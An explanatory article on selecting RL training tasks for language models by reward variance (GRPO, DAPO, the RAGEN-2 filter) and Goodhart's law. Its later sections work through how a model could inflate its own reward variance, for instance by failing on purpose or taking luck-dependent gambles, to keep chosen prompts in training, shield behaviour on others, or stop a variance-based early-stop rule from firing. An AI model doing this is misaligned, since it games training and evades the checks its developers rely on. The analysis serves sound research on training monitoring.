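# How agents can inflate reward variance and other training proxies, and how to monitor for it over long runs

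## What is reward variance, and why do trainers choose data by it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is now a standard stage in building language models that solve mathematics problems, write code or operate other software. This training takes a lot of computing power, and much of it is wasted on tasks that the model always solves or never solves. Many developers therefore choose training tasks by their reward variance, which measures how much the model's scores differ across attempts at the same task.

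The model's own behaviour produces its reward variance, so a capable model might be able to raise it without making the tasks any more useful to learn from. Developers might not notice if it did this over thousands of training steps. Trainers rely on reward variance because of how a single training step works.

### How a group of attempts becomes an update

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For any prompt, the policy gives a probability to every possible response, and the training system samples responses according to those probabilities. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which may be a single written answer or a long series of tool calls. A grader then gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. For a math problem, the grader can be a few lines of code that return 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

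A policy-gradient update uses these rewards to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. For each rollout, the training system calculates a small change to the parameters that would make that rollout more probable. It then multiplies the change by the rollout's advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the model usually does on that task. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, those with a negative advantage become less likely, and those with an advantage of zero don't change the parameters.

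Computing an advantage requires an estimate of the reward the model usually gets. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network of similar size to supply this estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes less compute because it needs no second network, and used it to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. GRPO runs the model several times on the same question and uses the group's average reward as the estimate. It subtracts that average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The DeepSeekMath training run used 64 attempts per question; other developers use 8 or 16.

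Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds five times. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625, so each success is 0.375 above the average and each failure is 0.625 below it. The variance of the eight rewards is 0.234 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure an advantage of about −1.29. The update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

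Now suppose that all eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 1, so every difference from the average is zero, and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software typically adds a tiny constant to the divisor.) The model has nothing to learn from the group because no attempt is better or worse than another. Eight failures have the same effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these unanimous groups "silent" and cautions that the label describes only one sample. The problem may still matter, and another eight attempts at it may well have mixed results.

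### The formula for rewards of 0 or 1

The pass rate p is the share of rollouts on a task that succeed. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is also p. The average squared reward is p too, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it. Variance is the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward, so it equals p − p², or p(1−p). This can be rewritten as 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so the variance peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Using rewards of +1 and −1 instead quadruples every variance but keeps the tasks in the same order.

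Developers never observe a task's true pass rate, so they estimate it from a sample of rollouts, such as five successes in eight. The table shows how this affects tasks of different difficulty. Its last column uses a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). A system that keeps sampling until it has at least one success and one failure needs 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 rollouts on average, where p is the true pass rate.

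| True pass rate | Reward variance | Chance that eight rollouts all agree | Average rollouts until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 | 5.8% | 3.8 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% | 10 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 100 |

If a model solves a task 99 times in 100, then more than nine times in ten, every attempt in a group will get the same reward and the group will provide no training signal. The wasted computation is itself a reason to prefer tasks the model solves about half the time.

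### Why low variance means a weak update

There is also a mathematical reason that applies to rewards of any kind. Let R be the reward of a rollout, A be R minus the task's average reward, and s be the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more probable (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of its probability). The expected update from one task, before any penalty terms, is the task gradient g, which is the average of A times s over all the rollouts the model might produce.

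The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds that the average of a product of two quantities can never exceed, in size, the square root of the average square of one times the square root of the average square of the other. Take A as one of the quantities and, as the other, the part of s that points along any fixed direction. The average of A² is the reward variance, by definition. The part of s along a single direction cannot be longer than s itself. Since this holds for every direction, including the direction of g, it follows that

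‖g‖ ≤ √Var(R) × √E[‖s‖²],

where the double bars denote length and E an average over rollouts. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give the proof in this form. People often describe the second factor as a constant, though strictly it differs somewhat from task to task and changes as the model changes.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the gain in expected reward from one update. For a small update, this gain is roughly proportional to the square of the gradient's length. The bound on the length grows with the square root of the variance, so the bound on the gain grows in direct proportion to the variance. The paper also points out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this dependence. A mixed group from a task with a 90% pass rate then changes the parameters about as much as one from a task with a 50% pass rate, and only groups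 whose rewards are all the same contribute nothing. *LILO* reports that several teams trying to replicate DeepSeek's results got better performance without the division, in which case the bound applies again.

Reward variance only sets an upper limit on the strength of the task gradient. When the variance is near zero, the gradient must be weak. When the variance is high, the gradient can be strong but need not be, and even a strong gradient may point in a useless direction. Foster and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a question that asks whether a coin just tossed came up heads or tails. With a fresh toss for every rollout, the pass rate is one half and the variance is at its maximum of 1/4. Yet the reward doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so A and s are independent, each averages to zero, and the expected task gradient is zero. A real group of eight rollouts would still produce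 an update, because five guesses might happen to be right, but the update would be noise.

### Choosing tasks by variance

The mildest selection rule in wide use comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. As the team's model improved, more prompts produced groups in which every answer was correct, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to training. *DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which draws extra prompts and discards any whose 16 rollouts all succeed or all fail, until the batch has 512 mixed groups. The rule checks only whether a group's reward variance is zero. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the score rose from 42 to 50 when the team added dynamic sampling. This was the largest gain from any single change, but the team added dynamic sampling last, so the figure measures its effect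 on top of all the other changes.

Other papers have found the benefit less reliable. In the experiments of *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the model improved less with dynamic sampling than without it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, most hard prompts are discarded, which concentrates training on a narrow band of medium difficulty. For the hard prompts that remain, according to a theoretical analysis in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), the rule strengthens the penalty for wrong answers far more than the credit for the rare right ones.

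Foster and colleagues' learnability sampling ranks tasks by the variance of success, which they call "learnability", instead of only excluding tasks with zero variance. At each training step, it draws a pool of candidate questions, usually four times as many as the batch needs, and has the model attempt each one eight times. It then computes p(1−p) from each question's observed success rate p and trains on the questions with the highest values. In tests on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with three training algorithms, final test accuracy rose by roughly two to three percentage points, for instance from 53.2% to 55.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The models reached the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, but the extra attempts made each step slower. In one small-scale setup, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220.

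High reward variance allows a model to learn but doesn't guarantee that it will. Foster and colleagues continued training a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, using the same dataset and choosing questions that still had high variance. They found plenty of these questions, but the model's performance barely changed. They suggest several possible causes, including overfitting and the loss of old skills as the model learned new ones, but do not settle on one.

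*Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) uses the same quantity in a system where the model generates some of the tasks. Its method, Exploratory Iteration (ExIt), trains a model to improve on its own earlier answers. Each earlier answer, together with the history that led to it, can become a new task. A task's score is the variance of the final results in its group of rollouts, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the measure works for partial credit as well as pass-or-fail grading. A buffer of limited size holds the highest-scoring tasks, and training samples tasks with higher scores more often. A task made from the model's latest answer has no group of rollouts yet, so it starts with the score of the task it came from. The model's output therefore affects both which tasks are available and how they are ranked.

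Jiang and colleagues state explicitly that the score makes sense on the condition that tasks are deterministic, meaning the same actions always lead to the same outcome. In such a task, a mixture of successes and failures must come from differences in what the model did, which leaves room for improvement. All the tasks in their experiments were deterministic. They leave adapting the score to stochastic environments, where chance also affects the outcome, to future work.

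### Faster learning of what?

The best evidence that reward variance affects the speed of learning comes from a slightly different setting, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, no program can check whether a response is good, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Its score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers want. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. Other things being equal, a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, because scores can be in the right order and still hardly differ.

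To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models and used a separate, high-quality reward model as the "ground truth". After one pass through the data, reward variance at the start of training correlated at 0.98 with the increase in training reward and at 0.83 with the increase in ground-truth reward. One reward model ranked all responses correctly but had very low variance, and ground-truth reward rose more slowly with it than with much less accurate models. These correlations are based on only a handful of reward models. They also compare reward models across a whole set of prompts, so they support selecting individual tasks only by analogy.

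In a further experiment with publicly available reward models, one reward model gave the highest variance for every language model the team tested, and therefore the largest rise in the training score. It was also inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward did not rise to match. The high variance made the language models learn quickly, but part of what they learned was how to get high scores from an inaccurate reward model. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that does not serve the purpose the score was meant to measure.

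### Goodhart's law

Selecting training data by reward variance adds another proxy. The reward stands in for skill, and its variance stands in for how much a task can teach. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the broader form now known as Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it or use it for control.

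OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

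*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest, and no choice of proxy avoids it. Any inexact measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for high values of the measure also selects for large errors. A task with four successes in eight may be in the batch only because the model had an unlucky run on a problem it usually solves. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values where it no longer tracks the goal as it did before, as happened with the boat. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden. Late in training, for example, most of the tasks still at a 50% pass rate could be ones with ambiguous wording or random outcomes.

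In causal Goodhart, whoever relies on the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, if a developer made the grader flip some of its verdicts at random, reward variance would rise on every task whose pass rate isn't one half, but the model would learn nothing extra.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes it as the policy actively manipulating the proxy, and sets it aside because models at the time were too weak to do this. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by the source of the agent's motive. The agent may already want something else and act knowing that the regulator will select by the metric. Or the regulator may create the motive by rewarding the metric, which they name after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. A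 language model rewarded for writing high-variance tasks is in the same position as the cobra breeders. A model whose tasks are only filtered by variance gets no such reward, and would need some other reason to inflate the variance.

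## How does a variance filter work, and where does it fail?

RAGEN-2, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, trains language models to act as agents over several turns. At each turn, the model reads the state of a game, website or problem, writes out its reasoning and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state. The system filters tasks by reward variance but does not reward the model for producing it. The paper also warns that a model could inflate its own reward variance.

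### The problem the filter was built for

Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning stays fluent and varied but would fit one puzzle as well as another. This fault is easy to miss because developers usually watch entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are for a single input. Entropy can stay high while the reasoning loses its connection to the input.

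They explain this by dividing an update into the task gradient, which depends on rewards, and regularisation, a set of extra terms that keep training stable. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards a reference version of itself, and an entropy bonus encourages varied output. Neither depends on rewards. When a prompt's reward variance is low, the task gradient must be weak, but the regularisation is just as strong. Regularisation then makes up most of the update and pushes the model's reasoning the same way whatever the prompt says.

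To check this, the team sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the task and regularisation gradients in each. The task gradient grew with variance, while the regularisation gradient stayed about the same. Some task gradient remained even where variance was close to zero, but it carried almost no useful information. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation. The paper proves that if rewards contain any random noise, this division amplifies it, and the minimum error in the update grows in inverse proportion to the variance.

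### The filter, step by step

In the standard configuration, each training step works as follows:

1. The model attempts each of eight prompts 16 times, which gives 128 rollouts.
2. For each prompt, the system computes the variance of the 16 rewards.
3. It ranks the eight prompts from highest variance to lowest.
4. It adds up all eight variances and multiplies the total by a fraction ρ, usually 0.9. Starting from the top of the ranking, it keeps prompts until their combined variance reaches that threshold.
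5. It updates the model using only the rollouts from the prompts it kept.

The filter ranks the eight prompts by variance, from V₁ (highest) to V₈ (lowest), and keeps the top k, where k is the smallest number for which V₁ + … + Vₖ ≥ ρ(V₁ + … + V₈). Suppose the variances are 6, 5, 4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 16, so with ρ = 0.9 the threshold is 14.4. The top three add up to 15, so the filter keeps those and drops the other five. In one of the team's tests, the filter kept a similar number, an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight.

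A ρ of 0.9 therefore keeps the prompts that account for 90% of the variance, which may be far fewer than 90% of the prompts. The paper's formal definition and the code documentation in RAGEN's *DeepCoder Experiment Runs* both use the share of variance, although one appendix of the paper describes the setting as keeping the top 90% of groups. The documented run also excludes prompts with zero variance before ranking the rest.

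The team calls this rule top-p filtering. They compare it with top-k filtering, which keeps a fixed share of the prompts regardless of how their variances are distributed. As more prompts produce identical rewards late in training, the top-p rule keeps fewer prompts. The system generates all the rollouts before filtering and, unlike DAPO's dynamic sampling, doesn't replace the ones it discards. Filtering still saves time because fewer rollouts enter the gradient calculation. In tests on one task, each training step took 26 to 41% less time.

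The rule is also relative, so a change in one prompt's variance affects the others. In the example above, suppose the variance of the last prompt rose from 0.1 to 6. The threshold would rise to 19.7, and the filter would keep four prompts instead of three. The loss is an average over the prompts kept, so each of the original three would drop from a third of the weight to a quarter, and the new prompt would get the remaining quarter. If the new prompt's variance came from noise, a quarter of the batch would be wasted.

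The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists other methods that use variance in similar ways. One combines selection by reward variance with replay of earlier data. Three others make a few trial attempts at each prompt, then distribute the remaining rollouts according to the variance they observe. In those three, a prompt with inflated variance would receive extra computation as well as being included in the update.

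### How much does it help?

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, for up to 400 updates. The filter helped this model most on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. With PPO as the training algorithm, the highest success rate during training rose from 12.9% to 28.9% with the filter. On FrozenLake, a navigation game, it rose from 67.0% to 77.9%. Two mathematical tasks left little room for improvement. The rate rose from 92.6% to 93.2% on MetaMathQA and stayed at 97.9% on Countdown, an arithmetic game.

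The team repeated the comparison with other algorithms, model sizes and types of input. Across the 40 pairs of results in their main table, the filter raised peak success in 30, made no difference in two and lowered it in eight. Most losses were around one percentage point or less. The gains for an image-reading model on FrozenLake were above 50 points.

The paper reports several different gains for the same 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban:

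| Experiment | Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Success without filter | Success with filter (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, PPO | 8 × 16 | 12.9% | 28.9% |
| Comparison with trajectory-level filtering | 8 × 16 | 12.9% | 23.6% |
| Batch-shape test | 8 × 16 | 15.6% | 23.6% |
| Batch-shape test | 32 × 4 | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Batch-shape test | 64 × 2 | 18.8% | 27.3% |
| Comparison of filter types | Not stated | 17% | 38% |

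The filter helped in every row, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The top three rows have the same batch shape, but their filtered results vary by more than five points. The unfiltered model also did much better with 32 prompts and four rollouts each than with eight prompts and 16 each, so part of the filter's benefit may come from making up for a poor batch shape.

The comparison of filter types raises further doubts. Wang and colleagues describe top-p as consistently better than top-k, yet in this comparison top-k filtering with half the prompts reached 44%, against 38% for top-p. Keeping the half with the lowest variance reached 29%, below the 44% for the high-variance half but above the 17% for no filter. If low-variance prompts do harm by letting regularisation dominate, training on them alone should not beat training on everything. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this result,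 which may be another sign of how much individual runs vary.

### What the quartile experiment can and cannot show

For a more direct test, the team sorted Sokoban prompts by reward variance at each step, divided them into four equal groups, and trained a separate model on each group. From the highest-variance group to the lowest, the models reached success rates of 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The team calls this decline monotonic, but the model trained on the lowest-variance group did slightly better than the one before it. The clear difference is between the top two groups and the bottom two, whose variances were both close to zero and so differed little.

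The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports choosing prompts whose variance is naturally high, but it doesn't show that raising the variance of a given prompt would make it more useful. They treat the result as direct causal evidence that variance improves learning. The experiment controlled which prompts each model trained on, but those prompts differed in more than their variance. Across prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.63 with reward, since a Sokoban prompt that the model never solves has both low reward and low variance.

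Another of their experiments, on trajectory-level filtering, comes closer to that question. The system keeps all eight prompts but uses only 64 of the 128 rollouts, choosing those with the highest and lowest rewards for each prompt. This artificially raises the variance within each group. Success rose from 12.9% without a filter to 16.8%, compared with 23.6% when the system selected whole prompts. A measure of how much the model's reasoning depended on its input fell from 0.83 without a filter to 0.20, while selecting whole prompts raised it to 1.80. The team concludes that forcing variance within a naturally low-variance prompt amplifies noise. The researchers produced the extra variance themselves, by choosing among rollouts the model had already made.

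### When the filter makes no difference

The clearest failure was on FrozenLake with GRPO. In the main comparison, which used eight prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, the filter lowered peak success from 70.9% to 67.9%. In a separate run with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, the drop was 5.0 points.

To predict when this will happen, Wang and colleagues calculate the reward variance of each prompt in a batch, then divide the standard deviation of these variances by their mean. A high ratio means that some prompts have a lot of variance and others almost none, so a filter can separate them. If the ratio is low, all the prompts have similar variance, and dropping the lowest-ranked ones is little better than dropping prompts at random. Developers can calculate the ratio from a single batch before training starts.

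| Setting | Ratio | Change in success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 14-billion-parameter model | 1.29 | +4.6 points |
| Sokoban, 3-billion-parameter model | 1.16 | +3.2 points |
| FrozenLake, 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO | 0.33 | −5.0 points |

Three settings are too few to establish where the dividing line is. The five-point loss on FrozenLake is also hard to explain by discarded data, because given the mean and minimum variance reported for that batch, a ρ of 0.9 could remove at most seven of the 32 prompts. Some of the loss may be variation between runs.

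Also, the reported variances are probably standard deviations. With rewards of 0 or 1, the variance of eight rollouts cannot exceed 0.29, but the average reported for FrozenLake is 0.54. A small penalty for badly formatted answers doesn't seem enough to explain the gap. Anyone comparing their own ratio with these should calculate it using both variances and standard deviations.

The ratio also can't be used to tell useful variance from noise. If a few prompts in a batch had inflated variance and the rest had very little, the ratio would be high, wrongly suggesting that filtering would help.

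A filter also cannot help a model that has come to repeat the same poor action in every rollout. *AgriManager* (2026) reports an example from a system that trains language models to make farm-management decisions. Doing nothing earns a small, dependable reward, while money spent on the crop improves the yield only later. Once the model does nothing in all four rollouts for a prompt, the reward variance is zero and the filter removes the prompt. If this happens to every prompt in the batch, there is nothing left to train on. A version of the model that wrote out its reasoning before acting tried a wider range of actions and avoided this problem. Its average reward reached about four times the reward for doing nothing.

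### Variance from slippery ice

FrozenLake is the only one of RAGEN-2's seven environments in which chance affects the outcome. The agent must cross a grid of frozen tiles to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The ice is slippery, so in the standard version 2% of moves do not go as the agent intended.

Wang and colleagues varied this randomness from 0% to 100% and compared results with and without the filter. Median success fell in both cases as randomness increased. Runs with the filter did clearly better from 0% to 50%, but that advantage disappeared at 80% and 100%. The model's reasoning also depended less and less on its input.

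The explanation is the same as for the coin toss: chance adds variance but nothing to learn. Suppose an agent always chooses the same safe route. Without any slipping it succeeds every time, so its reward variance is zero. If slips make it fail one time in five, the variance rises to 0.16, even though the agent's choices are the same as before. It has raised its reward variance without any intention of doing so. (Noise can also lower the total. If slips cut a pass rate from 50% to 20%, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.16.)

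The paper's appendix separates the two sources of variance. It treats each reward as the sum of μ, the average reward for what the model did, and a random error that averages zero whatever the model did. If σ² is the variance of the error, then

Var(R) = Var(μ) + σ².

The error cancels out of the expected task gradient, so only Var(μ) can contribute to it, but the filter measures only the total variance, Var(R). The appendix also proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is at most √G × √Var(R)/σ, where G is the number of rollouts per prompt. If all the variance comes from chance, Var(R) equals σ² and the limit is √G, or 4 for a group of 16 rollouts, even though the true ratio is zero.

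In the FrozenLake experiment, the same randomness applied to every prompt, so the variance ranking gradually became uninformative. The result could be worse if only some prompts were noisy. A task the model had otherwise mastered would move up the ranking because of its noise and take up part of the update that would have gone to tasks the model could still learn from. The team didn't test this uneven case, which is closer to what deliberate inflation would look like.

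A faulty grader can have the same effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses graders that accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and shows that the gradient vanishes when their verdicts are no better than chance. Rewards can also differ simply because some outputs are valid JSON, a standard data format, and others are not. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) describes a model that converts documents into structured data and was trained on prompts chosen by reward variance. To account for formatting errors, the developers' filtering script also calculates the variance among valid outputs alone.

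### The published warning

In their list of limitations, Wang and colleagues write that a "capable model could game the filtering criterion by artificially inflating reward variance" and that this risk is worth monitoring over long training runs.

None of their experiments involves a model that tries to raise its reward variance or checks whether one has done so, and they don't say how a model would do it or what developers should monitor. However, their noise experiment shows that the filter cannot distinguish useful variance from useless variance. A model that inflated its variance on a prompt could therefore get that prompt into the update, but the experiment gives no evidence that any model would try.

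### Inflation could also hide a warning sign

Developers also use reward variance to tell when training is going wrong. In *RAGEN*, the forerunner of RAGEN-2, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that agents often improved at first and then collapsed into repetitive reasoning. They tracked the standard deviation of rewards as an early warning. In one FrozenLake run with PPO, the standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, and average reward collapsed at step 90. In a simple gambling task, it reached its lowest point around step 70, before average reward peaked at step 120. In Sokoban, the standard deviation and average reward fell together near step 10, so there was no advance warning.

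Falling variance can also mean that the model now solves most of its tasks. In the FrozenLake run, performance was still close to its best when the standard deviation dropped. Developers can use a drop to detect that something has changed, but they need other measurements to find out what.

The same paper introduced an earlier version of the filter, which kept a fixed percentage of prompts, choosing those with the highest standard deviation. The early warning relied on the same statistic. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping 75% of prompts extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse.

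RAGEN-2 turns the warning into an automatic rule that stops training if, for five updates in a row, reward variance stays below 10% of its average over the first ten updates. A model that inflated its reward variance could keep its prompts in training and also prevent this rule from stopping the run. A separate rule stops training when the success rate on validation tasks stays below 1% for five checks in a row. Inflated variance would not directly affect this second rule, but the rule catches only models that fail almost every validation task.

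## What would lead a model to inflate its own reward variance?

A model could inflate its reward variance to keep prompts of its choosing in training and to prevent a run from stopping early. But neither of these raises its reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that earns reward. Unless the developers reward variance directly, something other than reward must lead the model to inflate it.

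### Filtering by variance and rewarding it

When rewards are 0 or 1, a task's expected reward is its pass rate p. The task gradient is therefore ∇p, the direction in parameter space in which the pass rate rises fastest. A filter gives each task a weight w, which is 1/k if the task is one of the k it keeps and zero otherwise. For a batch of eight tasks, the expected update is

w₁∇p₁ + w₂∇p₂ + … + w₈∇p₈.

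The weights depend on the model's behaviour, because its rollouts determine the variances. But the training software computes the weights first and then treats them as constants. If it also differentiated the weights with respect to the parameters, the update would contain extra terms of the form p∇w, which would reward the model for getting tasks into the batch. Without those terms, the update still pushes the model towards success on every task in the batch.

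There is a possible objection, which is that the filter judges a task by the same rollouts that go into the update. With rewards of 0 and 1, this makes no difference to the direction. Successful rollouts point, on average, along ∇p/p, and failed ones along −∇p/(1−p). If a fraction m of the group succeeds, weighting each rollout by its advantage gives an average update of

[m(1−m) / p(1−p)] × ∇p.

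The number in front of ∇p is never negative. Whichever groups the filter selects, the average push is towards success.

Rewarding variance has a different effect. At pass rate p, the variance is p − p², and its gradient is (1−2p)∇p. When p is 0.2, the factor 1−2p is 0.6, so the model learns to succeed more often. At 0.5 the factor is zero. At 0.8 it is −0.6, so the update trains the model to fail more often at a task it usually solves.

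A developer might instead add variance to the ordinary reward as a bonus, multiplied by some number β. The gradient is then [1 + β(1−2p)]∇p. If β is 1 or less, training raises the pass rate whenever it is below 100%. If β is 2, training raises pass rates below 75% and lowers those above it.

### What inflation costs the model

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the variance depends only on the pass rate, so a model can change it only by succeeding more or less often. A model that passes less than half the time can raise the variance by solving the task more often, which is what the developers want, but one that passes more than half the time has to fail on purpose. For example, a model that solves a task nine times in ten has a reward variance of 0.09. To reach the maximum of 0.25, it would have to solve the task only five times in ten, which would lower its expected reward by 0.4 per rollout.

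Graded rewards, which give partial credit, can let an agent inflate reward variance without lowering its average reward. Suppose an agent can submit a safe partial solution that always scores 5, or attempt a full solution that scores 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Both average 5, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either one, but the variance is 0 for the safe choice and 25 for the gamble. Five of the seven environments in RAGEN-2 use graded rewards, including Sokoban and an online shopping task.

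Choosing the full solution counts as variance inflation only if the result depends on luck. If the result depends on how the agent approaches the task, the filter should keep the prompt. The agent can inflate variance without lowering its expected reward only if it can't predict how the gamble will turn out. If it knew which attempts would score 10, it would lose reward every time it made a different one.

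A model has less room to inflate its reward variance as its average reward nears the maximum. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and average m, their variance can't exceed m(10−m), which is 25 when the average is 5 but only 9 when the average is 9. A model averaging 9 would have to lower its average to get a variance above 9.

Graded rewards also create an exception to the rule that filtering gives no incentive. The safe choice that always scores 5 has the same average as a long shot that scores 50 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight rollouts with one long shot and seven safe choices, the variance is 253 if the long shot succeeds and about 3 if it fails. A filter is therefore likely to keep the group after a win and drop it after a loss. The wins make long shots more probable, while most of the losses never reach the update. Over many steps, the model could learn to gamble even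 though gambling gains it nothing on average. The even gamble between 0 and 10 doesn't have this effect, because a win and a loss raise the group's variance equally. The long-shot effect follows from the arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues don't report seeing it.

### How one prompt can crowd out the others

With graded rewards, one prompt can also dominate a batch. The RAGEN-2 filter keeps prompts in descending order of variance until they account for a share ρ of the total variance. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and eight prompts have variances of 2.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows what happens when only the first variance changes.

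| Variance of first prompt | Total variance | Threshold (90%) | Prompts kept | First prompt's share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7.2 | 6 | One sixth |
| 20 | 26 | 23.4 | 4 | One quarter |
| 60 | 66 | 59.4 | 1 | All of it |

The other seven prompts have the same variances in every row, but their share of the update falls from five sixths to zero. In general, a single prompt makes up the whole update once its variance reaches ρ/(1−ρ) times the combined variance of the others. With ρ = 0.9, the threshold is nine times their combined variance, which is 54 in this example.

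This can hardly happen when rewards are 0 or 1. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the highest possible variance is 0.267, and the lowest above zero is 0.0625, when a single rollout differs from the rest. The highest is less than nine times the lowest, so one prompt cannot exclude all the others if any of them has mixed results. A variance of 60 requires a gap of at least 15 points between the highest and lowest rewards. Developers can therefore limit crowding by putting all rewards on a narrow scale.

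A model could partly protect its behaviour on some prompts by inflating its reward variance on others, because prompts that are crowded out have no direct effect on that step's update. The protection would be incomplete because training on the remaining prompts changes the same parameters and can alter how the model responds to the dropped ones. However, nothing in the update would teach a model to do this deliberately.

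### When one network writes the tasks and attempts them

In self-play, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. Some systems reward the proposer when the solver gets mixed results, and often a single network plays both roles. That network then has a direct incentive to produce variance, but only as proposer. The training software applies the proposer's reward to the text of the task and the solver's reward to the text of the attempt, so no term in the update rewards the solver for failing.

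The two roles still share parameters, so what the network learns as proposer could affect how it behaves as solver. It might, for example, come to represent mixed results as a good outcome in general and then hold back on tasks it could solve. This is conjecture, and the solver's own reward discourages holding back. Separate networks would prevent this transfer, though a separate proposer could still raise variance by writing tasks whose outcomes depend on luck.

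### Selection among training runs

A model can also acquire a habit that its own updates don't reward, if some outer process keeps the models that have it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will later receive. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it is present but not revealed. An ordinary policy-gradient update counts only the reward from current rollouts, so any incentive to inflate reward variance for the benefit it might bring at later steps stays hidden.

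They used two deliberately simple problems to test what reveals such incentives. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it accepts a larger error now by predicting more than 0.5 for one, the other has no variance at the next step and becomes trivial to predict.

The other problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises its immediate reward by half a point, while cooperating raises its reward on the next move by a full point. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per move, and one that always defects scores −0.5. The designers set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so the agent should learn to defect.

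With ordinary training, learners in both problems almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the learning rule inside each run stayed the same, but many learners sacrificed immediate performance to improve their future data. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

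An outer loop wasn't always necessary. The team also tried Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with no selection between runs. In three of five experiments the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on its last move, which raises its current reward, and the algorithm wrongly credits that increase to the current action.

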